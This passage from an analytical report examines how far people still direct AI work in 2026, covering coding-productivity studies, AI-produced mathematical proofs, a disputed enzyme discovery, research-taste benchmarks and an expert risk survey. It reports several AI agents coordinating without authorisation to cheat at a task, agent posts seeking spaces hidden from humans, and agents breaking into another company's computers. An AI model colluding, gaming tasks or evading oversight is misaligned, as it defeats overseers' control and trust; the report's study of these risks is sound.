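Programming is the most advanced use of generative AI so far, so it is a good place to see what happens after people hand over their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools spanned three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task on their own. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

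| What the developers produced | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A seventeenfold increase in code led to only a 30 per cent increase in software releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. People still have to review the changes, decide whether they belong in the product and prepare a release, and AI has sped up these steps much less than it has sped up coding.

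They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows how severe this limit is. Let *X* be the amount of code that reaches a stage of production, *H* the human effort at that stage and *Y* the stage's output. If code and effort are equally important, then

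*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

When *X* and *H* are both 1, *Y* is also 1. If AI raises *X* to 2.8 and people work no harder, *Y* rises to about 1.24. Even with an unlimited amount of code from AI, *Y* would reach only about 1.26. The increase to 2.8 therefore captures nearly all the possible gain from more code, and any large further gain has to come from the human part of the work.

More software doesn't necessarily mean more influence on the public either. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

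This is evidence for the view of Kapoor and colleagues that organisations change more slowly than AI does. But the study covers little of the software that companies write for their own use and measures quality only indirectly, and its estimates may not apply outside programming.

The bottleneck could also be temporary. People slow AI down when they decide what gets released, so a company that wants more releases has a reason to automate those decisions too. If AI reviewers became good enough to trust, releases might quickly catch up with the amount of code being written, and people would lose influence over software just as AI's effect on it grew. Demand can't be automated in the same way, because an app for people still needs people who want to use it, but software that AI systems use would not face that limit.

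### Who set the goal and who decided what followed

Averages like these don't show the occasional piece of work that matters a great deal. In several episodes from 2026, people and AI systems found different ways to share the tasks of setting a goal, doing the work and making the decisions that followed.

In December, Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a question mathematicians had asked for decades. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that turn each vector in a space into another vector. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The question was whether every well-behaved operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. Claude proved that the answer is no. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) explains that the proof constructs an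 operator with no such part by joining larger and larger finite spaces and adding small disturbances. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. An AI system thus did the decisive work towards a goal that mathematicians had set long before.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis a few weeks earlier shows more clearly what happens next. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. He then asked Anthropic's chief executive about announcing it, since the company was about to list its shares. The Clay Mathematics Institute will decide whether to pay the million dollars it had offered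 for a proof. People therefore still made the decisions, but they did not yet understand the proof. It takes up 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that he did not yet understand why it was true.

Goals can also change during the work. Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude failed in an earlier attempt on the hypothesis but made unexpected progress on a related problem. The hypothesis says that certain solutions of an equation all lie on one line, and Claude raised the proven minimum share that do from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent. People had chosen the original problem, but the direction the AI system took determined the result.

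It is harder to assign credit for the enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found something resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team there had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't read them.

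This dispute bears on counterfactual influence as well as on how to divide credit. If the Copenhagen team already had the result, the agents' search would have changed little except perhaps the date when everyone else heard about it. Like many inventions on Ogburn and Thomas's list, the discovery would then have had more than one possible discoverer, one of them not human. Its importance was also uncertain, because nobody knew in early October what the enzymes do.

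People staged part of what looked like the start of an independent AI society on Moltbook, a social network that opened in January for AI agents only. Posts described a new religion and called for private spaces where agents could talk without humans watching, so agents seemed at first to be setting goals for themselves. But a person posing as an agent had written the widely shared post about private spaces, MIT Technology Review reported. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, roughly 88 each. Some agents surely wrote posts of their own, but Wiz also found that the site couldn't verify whether an AI system had written a post.

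In the July incident, OpenAI set the task, but about 1,200 of its agents communicated without authorisation and coordinated for days on ways to cheat at it. Greenblatt (2026) reported this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research.

Changing the aims of the people in charge would probably have altered these episodes more than changing the aims of the AI systems. Anthropic could have spent its computing power on something other than mathematics, and Moltbook's owner could have closed the site. This is some evidence that humans are still the main drivers in the causal sense. But cases that reach the newspapers are a biased sample, and they are least likely to include the most important kind, in which an AI system sets its own goal and meets it without attracting attention.

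### AI systems that help to build AI

The same questions matter more when the work is AI research, because whoever does it influences later systems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) cites reports that AI already does much of the research and development inside leading AI companies. The paper measures part of "research taste", which includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results.

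Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a new model and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI system being tested designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out. Each run had up to 40 hours on one specialised chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same limits. The best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

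The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a certain score, the model would need about 17 hours. This estimate is uncertain because there were only eight tasks, and the plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend continued for another year, they would be about 37 times as efficient as the experts, but it may not continue. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

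The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months. So AI systems' speed at reaching a good answer is improving faster than their ability to find an excellent one. Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance, whereas the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

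Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model label 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality. None contained a component that was entirely new to the research literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

The main limitation is that people chose the problems and, in the main experiment, provided a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54. That drop is not statistically significant, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. Still, the drop is consistent with the gap Kapoor and colleagues see between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones.

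*IdeaTaste* (2026) looks at an earlier stage of research, when scientists decide what to try. It compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four areas of computing with what human researchers there went on to publish. The proposals often matched human papers in their problems and motivations, but much less often in their concrete methods and plans. Using up to 17 times as many AI agents didn't close the gap. But because the measure rewards resemblance to human research, an AI system would get no credit for a better method that no human had thought of, so a low score could be a sign of poor taste or of originality.

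Together, the two studies suggest that AI systems can already influence how their successors get better at a given task, while people mostly decide which tasks count. Choosing the tasks gives people meaningful control, much like a breeder's, but that control is incomplete because many designs can earn the same score and differ in ways the score doesn't measure. An AI system choosing among those designs would affect its successors' character without anyone having asked it to. TasteVal doesn't test whether AI systems use that freedom to pursue aims of their own, and its results wouldn't distinguish a system doing so from one optimizing only for a high score.

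### What experts believe

No experiment can settle what will happen over the coming centuries, so researchers have also asked specialists for their opinions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They received 2,778 responses in late 2023, a response rate of about 15 per cent.

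One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5 per cent. Another group estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so the second probability can't really be higher than the first. The wording evidently affected the answers as much as any settled opinion.

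The low response rate adds more uncertainty. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The lower figure would fall to about 6 per cent of everyone contacted if none of the people who didn't respond agreed, and rise to about 91 per cent if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't rule them out.

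The questions also aren't about displacement as such, and respondents might disagree about whether a prosperous population with no say in its future counts as severely disempowered. The medians were the same in the previous survey, in the summer of 2022, even though ChatGPT was released between the two surveys and respondents' typical forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer.

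Surveys of this kind measure belief. Someone who trains neural networks knows a lot about how quickly AI is improving, but may know no more than other people about how parliaments lose power or why armies obey. The respondents also answered before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis or agents broke into another company's computers, so many may have changed their minds since.
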